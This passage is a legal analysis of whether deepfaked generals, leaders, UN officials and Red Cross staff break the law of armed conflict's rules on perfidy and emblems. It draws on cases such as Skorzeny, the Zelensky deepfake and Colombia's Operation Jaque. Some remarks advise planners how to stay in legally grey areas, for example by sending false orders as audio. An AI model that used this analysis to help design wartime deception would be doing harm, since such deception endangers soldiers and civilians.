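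On the narrow reading, the ban covers only "concrete visual objects", a phrase that the CCDCOE traces to a commentary by Waldemar Solf and to the Tallinn Manual. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps also use the phrase. A deepfaked uniform is made of pixels, and nobody wears it, so on this reading the video would not break the rule.

However, the phrase leaves it unclear whether a picture of a uniform is covered. The American handbook uses it to distinguish uniforms from codes, passwords and countersigns, which people do not recognise by sight on a battlefield. A picture of a uniform falls between the two because it is visual but not a physical object. The ICRC's commentary on AP I refers to "visible signs" and, as the CCDCOE notes, does not require them to be material.

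The ban also covers more than clothing. Case Matrix Network quotes a commentary by Michael Bothe and others, who think an army probably breaks the rule if it uses captured tanks in combat without first removing the enemy's markings. The wrong would be that the tanks look to the other side like its own.

The broad reading also includes symbols on a screen. The CCDCOE bases this reading on the purpose of the rule, which is to help the parties tell their forces apart. During the negotiations on AP I, the ICRC's representative said that uniforms and emblems distinguish allies from enemies and soldiers from civilians. A graphical symbol that everyone understands to stand for one side's troops can distinguish allies from enemies as well as a badge can. The legal scholar Jeffrey Biller, whom the CCDCOE cites, would also count web and email domain names and the formal signature blocks in emails.

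Biller's version goes too far. If a signature block is a military emblem, nearly every forged written order that helps an operation breaches Article 39, yet states have long listed bogus dispatches among lawful ruses. A more defensible version would cover only pictures of the things the article names, such as a video that shows the enemy's insignia, but not a forged email or a cloned voice.

Even this version does not fully fit a video call. Soldiers on the battlefield look at uniforms to decide whom to shoot, but an officer on a video call is deciding whether to obey. He relies on the general's face, voice and rank, and would probably obey the same general in civilian clothes. The fake uniform therefore does little harm to the system armies use to recognise each other.

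An opposing lawyer could reply that Article 39 prohibits any use of the enemy's uniform to favour a military operation, and that this covers a forger who shows a fake general in uniform to make him look authoritative. The narrow reading currently has more support in the manuals, but a state party to AP I cannot be confident that this reading would prevail.

### Before the attack, or only during it?

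Lawyers also disagree about when the ban on enemy uniforms applies. In the best-known case, which involved real uniforms, German commandos under Otto Skorzeny went behind American lines in American uniforms and vehicles during the Battle of the Bulge in the winter of 1944. They hoped to seize bridges over the Meuse and cause confusion in the Allied rear. After the war, prosecutors charged Skorzeny and others with improperly using the uniforms by entering combat in disguise and treacherously killing American soldiers, but the court acquitted them all.

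Case Matrix Network collects reasons for caution about inferring from the acquittal that soldiers may wear enemy uniform until they start to fight. The court gave no reasoning, and Knut Dörmann points out that the procedure required only a finding of guilty or not guilty. The judges may have accepted the defendants' view of the law or found the facts unproved. Dieter Fleck adds that the published analysis of the acquittal ignored both the drafting history of Article 23(f) and the conditions of modern war.

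For parties to AP I, the treaty has largely superseded the case. The UK Ministry of Defence writes that Article 39 clarifies the doubts the trial raised. In its view, commandos who wear enemy uniform to move freely through enemy-held territory break the rule, although they keep their right to prisoner-of-war status if caught. Bothe and his co-authors reach the same conclusion about saboteurs an army sends across the lines in enemy uniform. The ICRC's commentary also extends the ban to preparations for an attack.

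The United States, which is not a party, takes a different view. Its Army and Marine Corps let their forces use enemy uniforms outside combat, for example to collect intelligence or avoid detection, though soldiers caught doing so behind enemy lines risk being treated as spies. At the negotiations, the American delegate objected that a rule covering more than the attack itself would go beyond existing law.

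Canada has joined AP I, but its 2003 manual limits the ban to the time of the attack and reserves the right to use enemy emblems to favour its own operations. The Tallinn experts agree that customary law does not extend the ban beyond attacks. Some experts behind a manual on air and missile warfare consider any deceptive use of enemy uniform improper, even before or after an attack. The CCDCOE reports all of these positions and notes that lawyers have not settled whether the ban applies in civil wars, where one side might not wear uniforms.

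The two disputes combine in the case of a fake video call that shows State B's insignia and sends one of State B's companies into an ambush.

| When the ban applies | Only physical uniforms and insignia count | Images on a screen count too |
|---|---|---|
| Only during an attack (United States, Canada, Tallinn experts on custom) | No breach | Breach only if State A uses the video during the attack |
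| Also whenever the use favours a military operation (AP I) | No breach | Breach, even if the call comes the evening before |

A coalition could therefore find that one member may make the call the evening before and another may not.

### The swapped icons

The CCDCOE's case of the hacked force-tracking system does not involve perfidy, but it raises both disputes. State B's ground controller gives the pilots the enemy's correct position, but the system's swapped icons show friendly troops there. The pilots therefore suspend the attack, as their rules of engagement require.

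On the narrow reading, State A has not misused State B's emblems, because it has only altered data and has used no concrete object. On the broad reading, the icons are emblems, and it hardly matters when the ban begins, because the false icons stayed on the pilots' screens throughout State A's assault on the town. The CCDCOE does not choose between the readings, but it concludes that on the broad one State A would have violated customary law as well as AP I.

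If tribunals ever adopt the broad reading and extend Article 39 to screens, they have more reason to start with the icons on battlefield displays than with a deepfaked general's uniform on a video call. State B's pilots were using the icons for the same purpose as emblems, to decide whom to bomb.

### Foreign insignia, ships and aircraft

A planner should also check whose insignia a fake image or video shows. Article 39(1) forbids any use in an armed conflict of the uniforms or emblems of neutral states or other states outside the conflict, not only their use in attacks or military operations. Suppose a third country supplies State B with weapons but does not take part in the war. If showing a uniform in an image counts as using it, a fake video of that country's liaison officer in uniform is harder to defend than one of State B's own general.

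The law is more permissive at sea. Article 39(3) leaves the older rules on flags in naval warfare untouched, and those rules let a warship fly enemy colours as long as it shows its own before it fights. Case Matrix Network quotes German and US Navy manuals from the 1990s that state this rule. In 1914 the German cruiser *Emden* entered the harbour of Penang under Japanese colours, hoisted its own flag and torpedoed a Russian warship. If a captain may fly the enemy's real flag before fighting, he may presumably also show a picture of it on a video call. Military aircraft have never been allowed to bear false markings.

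On land, a planner can avoid most of the dispute over uniforms by sending the false order as audio. Even the broad reading of the uniform rule covers only what appears on a screen, and many officers will obey a familiar voice without seeing the speaker's face.

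## Political leaders and officials

A general can order a retreat, but a head of state can also surrender or make peace. Soldiers who hear from their president that the war has ended may believe that the law now protects them or requires them to spare the enemy.

The phrase "fake surrender" covers several different messages. A faked message in which the enemy's leader tells his own troops to lay down their arms is ordinarily a ruse. A false announcement that the deceiving side has surrendered is prohibited perfidy if that side then uses the lie to kill. Lawyers disagree about some versions of a third kind, the false ceasefire, armistice or invitation to talks.

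### A leader who tells his own troops to give up

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. They also inserted a false surrender message into the channel's live news ticker. In the video, the fake Zelensky stood at a lectern and told Ukrainians to lay down their arms and go back to their families. The video spread on Telegram, Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte.

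The fake video of Zelensky achieved little. In it, his head looked too big for his body and his voice was too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and Zelensky replied the same day with a video of his own. Nobody has identified a Ukrainian unit that surrendered because of the fake.

Later wartime fakes of leaders and officials had other aims. In June 2023, hacked stations in Russian regions near the border broadcast a fake Vladimir Putin declaring martial law and telling residents to evacuate. That November, deepfakes showed Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, calling for an uprising against Zelensky. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. None of these messages relied on a protection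 under IHL. A false admission of losses is ordinary misinformation, which Article 37 lists among lawful ruses.

A better forgery of Zelensky might have persuaded a battalion to surrender. Its soldiers would have relied on the law of war, expecting the Russians to spare them and hold them as prisoners of war. That makes a false call to surrender closer to perfidy than a false order to retreat. But perfidy also requires an intent to betray that confidence. If the Russians had treated them as prisoners of war, the soldiers would have received the protection they expected. They would have been wrong only about what their president wanted, which is a question of fact.

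Their capture does not change this result. AP I forbids capturing an enemy by perfidy, but a soldier who surrenders expects to be taken prisoner, so capturing him does not betray his trust.

American military doctrine supports this reading. It has long allowed a small force to bluff a larger one into surrendering by claiming to have it surrounded. Current doctrine also lets forces encourage enemy soldiers to desert or surrender. Soldiers who fall for the bluff also lay down their arms because of a lie, and the bluff is lawful as long as their captors spare them. A lie about the president's orders seems no worse than a lie about the size of the opposing force.

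Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) take the opposite view in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*. They discuss the synthetic videos that circulated in Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 showing officials giving surrender instructions. They write that a synthetic surrender call "simulating protected status with intent to deceive constitutes perfidy".

That formula does not fit the Zelensky video. The fake president was giving an order, and nobody obeys a president because IHL protects him from attack. The same reasoning applies to a forger who clones a foreign minister, even though many politicians are civilians and Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as perfidy. Soldiers who watch the minister on a screen trust his office. His civilian status does not affect what they do, because they are not deciding whether they may shoot him.

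"Intent to deceive" is also too broad a test, since every ruse involves it. The paper also identifies no one who was killed, injured or captured because of such a video. Its formula fits a video of the deceiver's own troops surrendering better. Elsewhere, the paper does mention surrendering combatants as protected people whom synthetic media might simulate.

The paper also proposes that governments defend against a fake by issuing a denial within minutes through official channels that use C2PA, a technical standard that attaches a signed record of origin to a file. This would help soldiers who can reach those channels, but not those who see the denial reposted elsewhere. In the paper's tests, the signature check recognised more than 99% of untouched files and none that had gone through ordinary compression or a social platform's re-encoding.

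A false call to surrender becomes perfidy if the people who make it plan to shoot the soldiers who obey. IHL forbids killing soldiers who have surrendered, whatever their reason for surrendering, so the shooters would be guilty even without a finding of perfidy. The perfidy rule separately prohibits the planned use of the false call to kill them.

The words "go back to your families" create a harder case. A soldier who drops his rifle and walks home has not surrendered to anyone. IHL does not protect him merely because he is unarmed, so an enemy pilot who sees him on the road may be entitled to attack. But the soldier may believe the law protects him because he has stopped fighting. Article 37 depends on what the deception led him to believe, even if he is wrong about the law. If the forgers wanted him to hold that belief so they could bomb the road, there is a good argument for perfidy.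 If he only thought the war was over and nobody would bother him, the argument is much weaker.

Some people will still want a broader ban because they reasonably worry that convincing deepfakes of surrendering presidents would give many soldiers a reason to doubt a real order to stop fighting. Wars usually end with such an order, and the troops have to believe it. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets announcing Japan's surrender in 1945 as an enemy trick and held out until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him of duty in person.

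Article 37 does not address that harm. A soldier who doubts his own president's order keeps fighting, and the enemy may go on fighting him, but doubt about an enemy's surrender endangers people trying to give up.

### A false report that the enemy has surrendered

Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crockett describe this kind of deception in the Lieber Institute's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). In their scenario, soldiers of the Blue Republic hold the city of Azure against heavy attacks by Redland and are close to withdrawing. Their commander then receives a video, apparently from headquarters, in which his Chief of Defense Staff says that Redland has agreed to surrender and that its troops will arrive within the hour to complete the process. He orders Blue soldiers to stand down and do nothing that looks hostile.

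The commander's communications specialist finds no sign of forgery in the video but cannot reach headquarters by any other channel. Soldiers and civilians are already celebrating in the streets when the outposts report large numbers of Redland troops slowly approaching. The troops enter the city and suddenly attack. Hours later, the Redland commander laughs at his Blue prisoner and tells him that Redland made the video.

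Jensen and Crockett classify this as perfidy because the attack could succeed only if the Blue soldiers relied on the law of war. The defenders would normally have fired on armed enemies walking towards the city, but they held back because they thought these men had surrendered, and the law of war forbids attacking people who have surrendered. Feigned surrender is one of Article 37's listed examples of perfidy, and the Redland commander's boast is the proof of intent that real cases usually lack.

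A lawyer for Redland could object that the defenders had other reasons to hold their fire, but the objection is weak if Redland's troops used the false surrender to get close. The defenders' chief had ordered them to hold fire, and they thought the danger had passed, neither of which involves legal protection. But the order made sense only because of the supposed surrender, and the treaty lists feigned surrender as perfidy without requiring anyone to separate a soldier's motives.

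It would be stronger if Redland had stayed where it was and shelled the celebrating soldiers. They would be standing in the open because they felt safe, and they would not be sparing any particular enemy. A tribunal might still call this perfidy because Redland feigned a surrender. But the soldiers' belief that the shooting had stopped would look more like a mistake of fact.

What the fake chief says matters even more than the method of attack. If he had said that Redland was retreating and that his men could rest, the same ambush would be a ruse. If Redland had used the false surrender only to surround and disarm the garrison without hurting anyone, AP I would still forbid it, but a state outside the treaty could dispute that.

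Without AI, Redland's real president could have told the same lie by announcing a surrender on television and then ordering the attack, which would also be perfidy. But he would have had to lie in public under his own name, and few governments would trust his next offer. A deepfake of the Blue chief lets Redland send the lie privately, in a voice the victims trust, and deny it afterwards.

The Blue commander did not have to let an armed column into the city. IHL protects soldiers who clearly show that they are surrendering, and under American doctrine the side that wants to stop fighting should communicate this unmistakably. He could have ordered the column to halt outside Azure, put down its weapons and send an officer forward. His failure to do so does not excuse Redland, which may also be held responsible for the civilians whom the false news drew out of shelter.

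### False ceasefires and offers to talk

Enemies sometimes have to talk, if only to exchange prisoners or collect the wounded. Under the customary rule in the ICRC's study, commanders may contact the enemy by any means but must act in good faith. Onishi explains that the rule is partly meant to create an exception to national laws that forbid soldiers to deal with the enemy. Envoys under a white flag traditionally carried the messages, and bodies such as the ICRC and parts of UN peace operations have also done so.

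Good faith applies first to the negotiations themselves. Onishi takes its meaning from the International Court of Justice's 1984 judgment in the *Gulf of Maine* case, a boundary dispute between Canada and the United States. The court described a duty to negotiate "with a genuine intention to achieve a positive result". A government that proposes talks only to distract the enemy, or to resupply its troops during the pause, has no such intention.

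Once the two sides have a deal, each must do what the other can reasonably expect, and neither may use the literal wording to evade that duty. Onishi repeats examples from Robert Kolb. One commander agreed to a ceasefire of thirty "days" and attacked at night. Another promised to shed no blood if a garrison surrendered, and then burned its soldiers alive.

How far the duty of good faith covers a deepfake depends on who appears to be speaking to whom. If State A sends State B's government a video of State A's president offering a ceasefire that State A does not intend to keep, State A has broken the duty, whether the video is real or synthetic. If State A instead fakes a video of State B's president announcing a ceasefire to his own soldiers, the two enemies do not appear to have communicated. A doctored video of this kind, showing Putin announcing peace with Ukraine, circulated in March 2022.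 If Ukrainian forces had made it for Russian soldiers, the duty would have been difficult to apply.

American doctrine on this point has changed. An older US Army manual called it treacherous to falsely broadcast to the enemy that the two sides had agreed to an armistice. Its reasoning covered lies told despite a moral obligation to speak the truth. That manual was still in force when the American delegate in Geneva argued that perfidy should concern only legal obligations.

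The Army and Marine Corps handbook that replaced it ties perfidy to protections under the law of war, and its examples of perfidy no longer include the false armistice. But it separately prohibits feigning non-hostile relations to gain a military advantage. An American force that broadcast a false armistice would probably violate that prohibition even if the broadcast were not perfidy. The handbook does allow troops to slip away unseen during a real ceasefire, informally arranged to collect the dead and wounded.

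Whether a false ceasefire is perfidy or only a breach of good faith affects who can be held responsible. If soldiers use perfidy to kill, they can go to prison, because treacherous killing is a war crime. Onishi treats a breach of the customary rule on good faith mainly as a wrong by the state. A claim against the state would have to rest on that specific rule, because the International Court of Justice has held that good faith is not by itself a source of obligations.

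#### Does a ceasefire create protection under IHL?

Rogier Bartels doubts it in Just Security's *Killing With Military Equipment Disguised as Civilian Objects is Perfidy* (2015). He writes mainly about a car bomb that killed a Hezbollah commander in Damascus in 2008, but he also discusses the part of the definition of perfidy that covers leading a soldier to believe he "is entitled to" protection. Bartels finds this part odd, because an enemy may lawfully attack an ordinary soldier at any time until he is a prisoner or otherwise out of the fight. He speculates that states added it to cover the classic trick of agreeing to a ceasefire and then attacking.

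If that was the aim, Bartels thinks the text may not achieve it. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier during a ceasefire breaks the ceasefire but does not violate IHL, which still applies and still allows attacks on combatants. A ceasefire therefore arguably gives soldiers no protection under IHL that an attacker could abuse. Bartels acknowledges that Dieter Fleck disagrees. Fleck gives the example of a party that commits perfidy by making a humanitarian agreement to suspend combat, intending to launch a surprise attack on an adversary who relies on it.

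The drafting records support Bartels on ordinary ceasefires, as Onishi accepts, because they show that the drafters wanted to keep "bilateral, local arrangements" out of Article 37. The Hague Regulations also support Bartels. They let a party denounce an armistice after a serious violation, and resume fighting at once in urgent cases, but do not describe the violation itself as a breach of the laws of war.

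There is a textual argument on the other side. AP I defines the rules applicable in armed conflict to include rules in international agreements that bind the parties. A formal armistice between two governments is such an agreement, and it is hardly a "local arrangement". On this argument, a fake president who announces a national armistice would be closer to perfidy than a fake colonel who announces a truce in one valley. The British manual, which treats a false armistice as perfidious when it makes the enemy lay down his arms, fits this reading. But the distinction would then depend on the formality of the agreement, although a false local truce can be just as deadly to the soldiers who believe it.

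Bartels has the stronger case on bare ceasefires. Other agreements are different because IHL itself protects the people or places they cover. AP I, for example, forbids the parties to extend military operations into a zone they have agreed to demilitarise, if doing so would violate the agreement. The Geneva Conventions call for local truces to remove the wounded. A false report of such an agreement can lead soldiers to rely on those protections. The table assumes that the deceiver plans to exploit that reliance and kills enemy soldiers as a result.

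| False message | What the soldiers rely on | Is it prohibited perfidy? |
|---|---|---|
| "A ceasefire starts at noon" | The enemy's promise to stop shooting | Doubtful under AP I, though some manuals suggest that it is |
| "There is a truce to collect the wounded" | IHL's protection of the wounded and of medical staff | Arguably, if attackers pose as either |
| "Both sides have demilitarised the hospital district" | IHL's ban on military operations there | Probably |
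| "Come and talk under a white flag" | IHL's protection of envoys | Yes |

#### Luring a leader to peace talks

A forger can exploit the protection that IHL gives to envoys without a physical white flag. Suppose State A clones a mediator's voice, invites State B's generals to a farmhouse with a promise of safe passage as envoys, and then bombs the house. The generals came because they believed the law made them inviolable, so this is perfidy. If the cloned voice had merely suggested a private meeting, State A would have been relying on the generals' curiosity or ambition, and the same bombing would be harder to classify.

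The people lured to the farmhouse may be civilians, such as a foreign minister and her staff. Civilians are not clearly "adversaries" under AP I, because that term is usually taken to mean the opposing forces. But IHL forbids attacks on civilians who are not taking direct part in the fighting, so the bombing would be unlawful even if it were not perfidy. The older rule in the Hague Regulations is wider than the one in AP I. Bartels notes that it covers combatants and civilians on the opposing side, and the older US Army manual read it as a ban on assassination.

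### UN and neutral officials

A message about a ceasefire or safe passage may be more convincing if it seems to come from an official outside the war. Two provisions might cover the impersonation of such an official, though neither mentions faces or voices. Article 37(1)(d) concerns the "signs, emblems or uniforms" of the UN and of states outside the conflict, and Article 39(1) bans the use of those states' flags and military insignia.

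A cloned face is not a uniform or an emblem, so only the word "signs" might cover it. It probably does not, because signs, like emblems and uniforms, let strangers identify anyone who displays them, whereas a face identifies one person. This is true even if soldiers recognise the UN Secretary-General's face as readily as a blue helmet. Article 39(1) does not include the word "signs". A fake Swiss foreign minister who speaks in a plain suit in front of a blank wall therefore probably breaches neither provision through her appearance alone.

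A flag in the background can change that. Article 39(1) covers the Swiss flag, so if the forger puts one behind her, the result depends on whether showing a picture of a flag counts as using it. The same dispute arises over uniforms on a screen. States added a separate rule for the UN emblem, Article 38, at the UN's request. Onishi explains that using the emblem in an armed conflict requires specific authorisation from a competent UN body. A forger who puts it on a fake UN envoy's lectern takes a legal risk for a small gain in realism.

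A face or voice can still be part of perfidy without being a sign, because Article 37's list contains only examples. A forger might use a UN official's cloned voice to tell a checkpoint that the approaching white cars carry unarmed UN observers. If the guards hold their fire because they think IHL protects the passengers, and gunmen then climb out and shoot them, the forger has feigned protected status by voice. The same would be true if a forger posed as a neutral state's ambassador and persuaded an air defence crew that an incoming bomber was his delegation's plane. As Onishi notes, under the ICRC's commentary the "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict" include the law of neutrality as well as IHL.

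Using the clone only to obtain information is different, because an officer who tells a fake neutral diplomat where his guns are has not relied on any protection. Article 39(3) also does not change the existing rules on espionage, even when a spy uses a neutral state's insignia.

Impersonators sometimes target officials from countries outside the war. In September 2024, US Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call after the caller pressed him on political questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The call would not have been perfidy even if a Russian agency had been behind it, because an American senator was not Russia's adversary in that war and the caller invoked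 no protection under international humanitarian law.

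## Humanitarian organisations

A force that poses as an aid organisation may break the ban on perfidy, the separate ban on improper use of emblems in Article 38 of AP I, or both. A force can break Article 38 without deceiving the enemy or causing casualties. For example, an army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks it even if the enemy never sees the truck.

An impersonation that is not perfidy may still be unlawful under Article 38, but that article covers only certain signs, and most aid organisations have none of them. Planners who avoid those signs can exploit much the same trust at less legal risk.

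### Who may use the red cross

The red cross began as a sign for armies. The First Geneva Convention, reproduced in the ICRC's *Emblem*, keeps the Swiss flag with its colours reversed as the sign of armed forces' medical services. According to the London think tank Chatham House, medical staff, facilities and vehicles may display it only if they belong to or are recognised by a party to the conflict and are authorised to use it. The ICRC may use it too.

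The ICRC's *Misuse (of the emblem)* defines misuse as any use that IHL does not expressly authorise. A civilian surgeon who sews a red cross onto his jacket without permission is misusing the emblem, even if he spends the day treating the wounded. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the ban on misuse is also part of customary law, so it binds states that are not party to AP I.

In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), the lawyer Jonathan Kwik and the defence-technology executive Adriaan Wiese discuss defensive software that might adopt a Red Cross disguise by itself. They quote a commentary by Michael Bothe and others, which finds a breach of Article 38 "whether or not deception was consummated", and infer that it makes no difference whether the operator intended or foresaw the misuse. They call this an initial assessment, and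 it concerns whether there is a violation, not whether anyone is criminally liable for it.

### A fake envoy from the ICRC

Völkerrechtsblog gives an example in which State A makes a deepfake of an ICRC representative inviting both sides to peace talks. State A sends it to State B's military commander, planning to attack State B's representatives on their way to the meeting. The analysis concludes that this clearly falls under the ban on perfidy.

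That answer is right for most versions of the case, but it doesn't identify the protection State B's representatives thought they had, which a lawyer has to do. The representatives may well be soldiers, whom State A may normally attack on the road, and an invitation from the ICRC does not by itself make them immune. The best candidate is the protection of envoys, on which the generals lured to the farmhouse also relied, and a competent forger will have the fake delegate promise safe passage.

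If State B's commander checks with the ICRC's real office and stays at home, nobody is harmed, so there is no prohibited perfidy. But if the fake delegate wore a badge with a red cross, State A arguably broke Article 38 as soon as it sent the video.

Now suppose the fake delegate asks the commander where his headquarters is, so that she can deliver letters from prisoners of war, and State A shells the address he gives her. The commander trusted the ICRC to be neutral and discreet. But he did not think State A was forbidden to shell his headquarters, and he was not holding his fire when he gave the address. State A could argue that it merely obtained information by a trick. State B could reply that the commander gave the address only because he was expecting a visitor whom the law obliged him to protect.

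State A has the slightly better argument on perfidy. Its adviser should still reject the plan, because the caller has to claim to be from the Red Cross, which is arguably unlawful in itself.

### The hijacked aid app

In the CCDCOE's case of the blocked bridge, State A breaks into the systems behind "e-Red Cross", a smartphone app that the ICRC uses to help people affected by the war, and sends the false announcement of aid to every user. The crowd holds up State B's reinforcements for several hours while State A attacks State B's troops across the river.

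The case fails as perfidy for two reasons. The message deceived only civilians, and State B's officers had no false belief about the law. State A exploited their respect for the law, but the people on the bridge really were civilians, and IHL did forbid the officers to shoot their way through.

The result could change if State A instead told State B's commander, in the ICRC's name, that a relief convoy would be using the bridge until noon and asked him to keep his tanks away. Suppose he holds them back to protect relief workers who do not exist, and his troops across the river die without support. State A has invited an adversary's confidence in a protection under IHL. The main remaining dispute would be whether the deaths followed closely enough from the lie.

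In the original case, the CCDCOE concludes that State A has "arguably" broken the rules on emblems and names. The First Geneva Convention restricts the words "Red Cross" as well as the emblem. Nobody may use them "either in time of peace or in time of war", except to indicate or protect the medical services and others that the Conventions cover. The CCDCOE reasons that when State A took over the app's messaging function, it in effect became the app's operator and used a protected name to spread a lie. The lie also risked damaging confidence in the ICRC's neutrality, which the rules are meant to preserve.

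State A would have a weak defence if it argued that it displayed nothing, because the ICRC itself had put the name on the app. A soldier who steals a real ambulance and drives it to the front full of ammunition is plainly misusing its red cross, even though he didn't paint it there.

The CCDCOE wrote "arguably" for a different reason. IHL expressly forbids misuse of the ICRC's symbols in the physical world, but it is less clear that the ban covers a cyber operation that only appears to come from the ICRC. If it does, State A broke the law by sending the message, and would have done so even if nobody had gone to the bridge.

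### What counts as an emblem online?

States wrote the rules with flags, armbands and painted roofs in mind. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 offers little clarity on protective emblems in cyberspace, according to the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute. Kwik and Wiese list domains, network gateways, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network) and metadata among the disputed cases, and think lawyers may have to judge each spoofing method separately. The table gives the most defensible answers on impersonation of the ICRC.

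| What the forger uses | Is it improper use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A red cross in a video, app or website | Probably | Viewers see the emblem itself |
| "Red Cross" in a letterhead or email signature | Probably | The First Geneva Convention protects the words |
| "Red Cross" in an account name or web domain | Arguably | The words are the same, but the setting is less formal |
| The letters "icrc" in a domain | Unclear | They are not the protected words, but may imitate the organisation's symbols |
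| A real delegate's cloned face or voice | Not by itself | A person is not an emblem |
| An IP address or metadata | Disputed | People rarely see it, although software may rely on it |

The first answer can be reconciled with the doubts about whether an enemy uniform on a screen counts as a uniform, because the two rules have different purposes. Armies take precautions because they expect their enemies to imitate them, and the law permits much of that imitation. It permits no deceptive use of the red cross, because soldiers are supposed to be able to rely on the emblem without checking, and a red cross on a screen can exploit that reliance just as a painted one can.

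The legal scholar Jeffrey Biller, whom the CCDCOE cites, argues that it is a violation to use the words "Red Cross" to formally mark a document as coming from the organisation, such as in an email signature block or on the letterhead of an attachment. On this approach, a forged letter of safe passage is a much clearer violation than a spy's remark in an online chat that he used to volunteer for the Red Cross.

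The exact words matter most when the impersonator uses a cloned voice. "This is the Red Cross, please hold your fire" uses the protected name, although it is unsettled whether saying it over the radio is enough to breach Article 38. "This is Anna, we met last week, please hold your fire" uses no protected name or sign, even if the officer who hears it recognises Anna as the ICRC delegate who visits his prisoners. If he holds his fire because he knows she is an aid worker, and gunmen then kill him, the call is perfidy. If nobody is harmed, it is hard to find a breach of Article 38.

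Metadata is a harder case because, like a flag, it can mark something as protected. A hospital might label its servers so that attackers leave them alone, and a military network that copied the label would exploit the same restraint. But IHL does not yet recognise any such label, which is one reason the ICRC is developing a digital emblem.

### Charities without a protected emblem

Article 38 does not cover the logos of Oxfam or Save the Children, but IHL protects their staff both as civilians and under a customary rule on humanitarian relief personnel. An attacker who poses as a staff member to kill an enemy therefore commits perfidy. If he does so only to get through a checkpoint and nobody is hurt, he has not misused a recognised emblem.

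A gunman who shoots an enemy while posing as an aid worker can be guilty of a war crime even if he invented the charity he claims to work for. Dehn rejects the view that the law punishes only the abuse of recognised organisations, because the ICC's crime of treacherous killing or wounding covers any feigned protected status. AP I gives that view some support, because the only perfidy on its list of grave breaches is the perfidious use of the red cross and other recognised protective signs.

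This leaves the law weak against an invented charity when the deception harms nobody, or when it leads to a capture in a civil war, where lawyers disagree about whether perfidy is prohibited. A Colombian operation in 2008 involved both situations.

### Operation Jaque

On 2 July 2008, Colombian commandos and intelligence agents freed 15 hostages from the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), guerrillas who had been fighting the government for more than four decades. The best-known hostage was Ingrid Betancourt, a French-Colombian politician whom the FARC had kidnapped in 2002 while she was running for president. The others were three American military contractors and 11 Colombian soldiers and police. The government called the rescue Operation Jaque, after the Spanish word for "check" in chess.

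The deception began with false orders that the Colombian military sent electronically and by courier, according to a CNN report by Karl Penhaul, republished in Equipo Nizkor's *Colombian military used Red Cross emblem in rescue* (2008). The messages convinced the guerrillas that their superiors wanted them to hand the hostages to a group of aid workers, who would fly them to another camp. The local commander, Gerardo Aguilar, known as César, expected the hostages to meet the FARC's leader, Alfonso Cano. This part of the plan was an ordinary ruse, because César was relying on his own chain of command.

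Posing as aid workers was the legally risky part of the operation. The Colombians copied earlier hostage releases that Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, had helped to arrange. They repainted two military helicopters and added a logo, a stylised red bird above blue leaves, for an invented "International Humanitarian Mission". The mission's website described it as a charity based in Barcelona, but the site was full of misspellings and listed nine zeros as its telephone number.

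Dehn reproduces a press account of what happened next. One helicopter landed beside a coca field while the other stayed out of sight. The team included a doctor, two nurses, agents posing as foreigners, two men in Che Guevara T-shirts and a fake television crew of two. Dozens of guerrillas stood around with their rifles on their backs while the fake crew filmed them. After 22 minutes, the helicopter took off with the hostages and two guerrillas, César and Alexander Farfán. The team overpowered the two guerrillas in the air. According to an account mainly from César's lawyer, the soldiers also struck them, partly stripped them and injected them with a sedative.

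#### The Red Cross bib

After the rescue, President Álvaro Uribe and his generals insisted that the team had used no genuine humanitarian emblem. In mid-July, CNN described photographs of a team member in a white bib with a red cross and the French words for "International Committee Geneva". Uribe then admitted that an officer had worn the emblem. The ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem* records his explanation that the officer had put on the bib in fear when he saw so many guerrillas as the helicopter was about to land. Uribe apologised to the ICRC and indicated that the officer would not be punished.

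On 4 August, a Colombian television station broadcast a longer video that contradicted this story. Vieira (2008), in *COLOMBIA*, reported that it showed the man already wearing the bib at a farm before the helicopters took off for the pickup. It also showed the team burning its emblems afterwards, while someone joked about "burning the evidence". Uribe acknowledged that the first inquiry had not uncovered the whole truth, and the Defence Ministry opened another.

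Wearing the bib would have been improper use even if the officer had put it on in a panic, because fear does not entitle a soldier to use the emblem. The video mattered mainly because it suggested that the team had planned the misuse and that its superiors might have known. Human Rights Watch (2008) called for an independent investigation into who in the chain of command knew or should have known about the misuse. It relied on Additional Protocol II, which Colombia had joined and which forbids misusing the emblem in civil wars.

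According to his lawyer, César said that the Red Cross symbol and the apparent presence of reporters helped to convince him. He had an obvious interest in blaming his capture on an illegal trick, but the account is plausible. If it is true, the bib was also part of the deception that led to his capture.

Colombia's vice-president, Francisco Santos, denied that the use of the emblem was a war crime, because "no one was killed or injured". He was probably right that it was not a war crime, since AP I and the ICC statute both require death or serious injury before misuse of the emblem becomes a crime of this kind. But misuse can be illegal without being a war crime. The ICRC's spokesman in Colombia, Carlos Ríos, told Vieira that the misuse violated IHL "whether or not it generates security problems".

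#### Was the capture perfidy?

To Dehn, the capture appears to meet every element of perfidy in AP I. The soldiers posed as an international aid mission, whose members would be protected civilians, and used the guerrillas' trust to seize two of them. If Colombia had been fighting another state bound by AP I, the treaty would almost certainly have prohibited the capture. But this was a civil war, and Dehn doubts that customary law bans perfidious capture in civil wars.

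Dehn also rejects a test based on the mission's primary purpose, because any government could claim a kinder motive for an operation it really meant as an attack. Such a test might excuse this mission if the team came to free the hostages and seized the guerrillas only as a side effect, but the facts do not fit that account well. César claimed that just before take-off the agents told him he had to come along to talk to Cano, which suggests that they planned to capture César.

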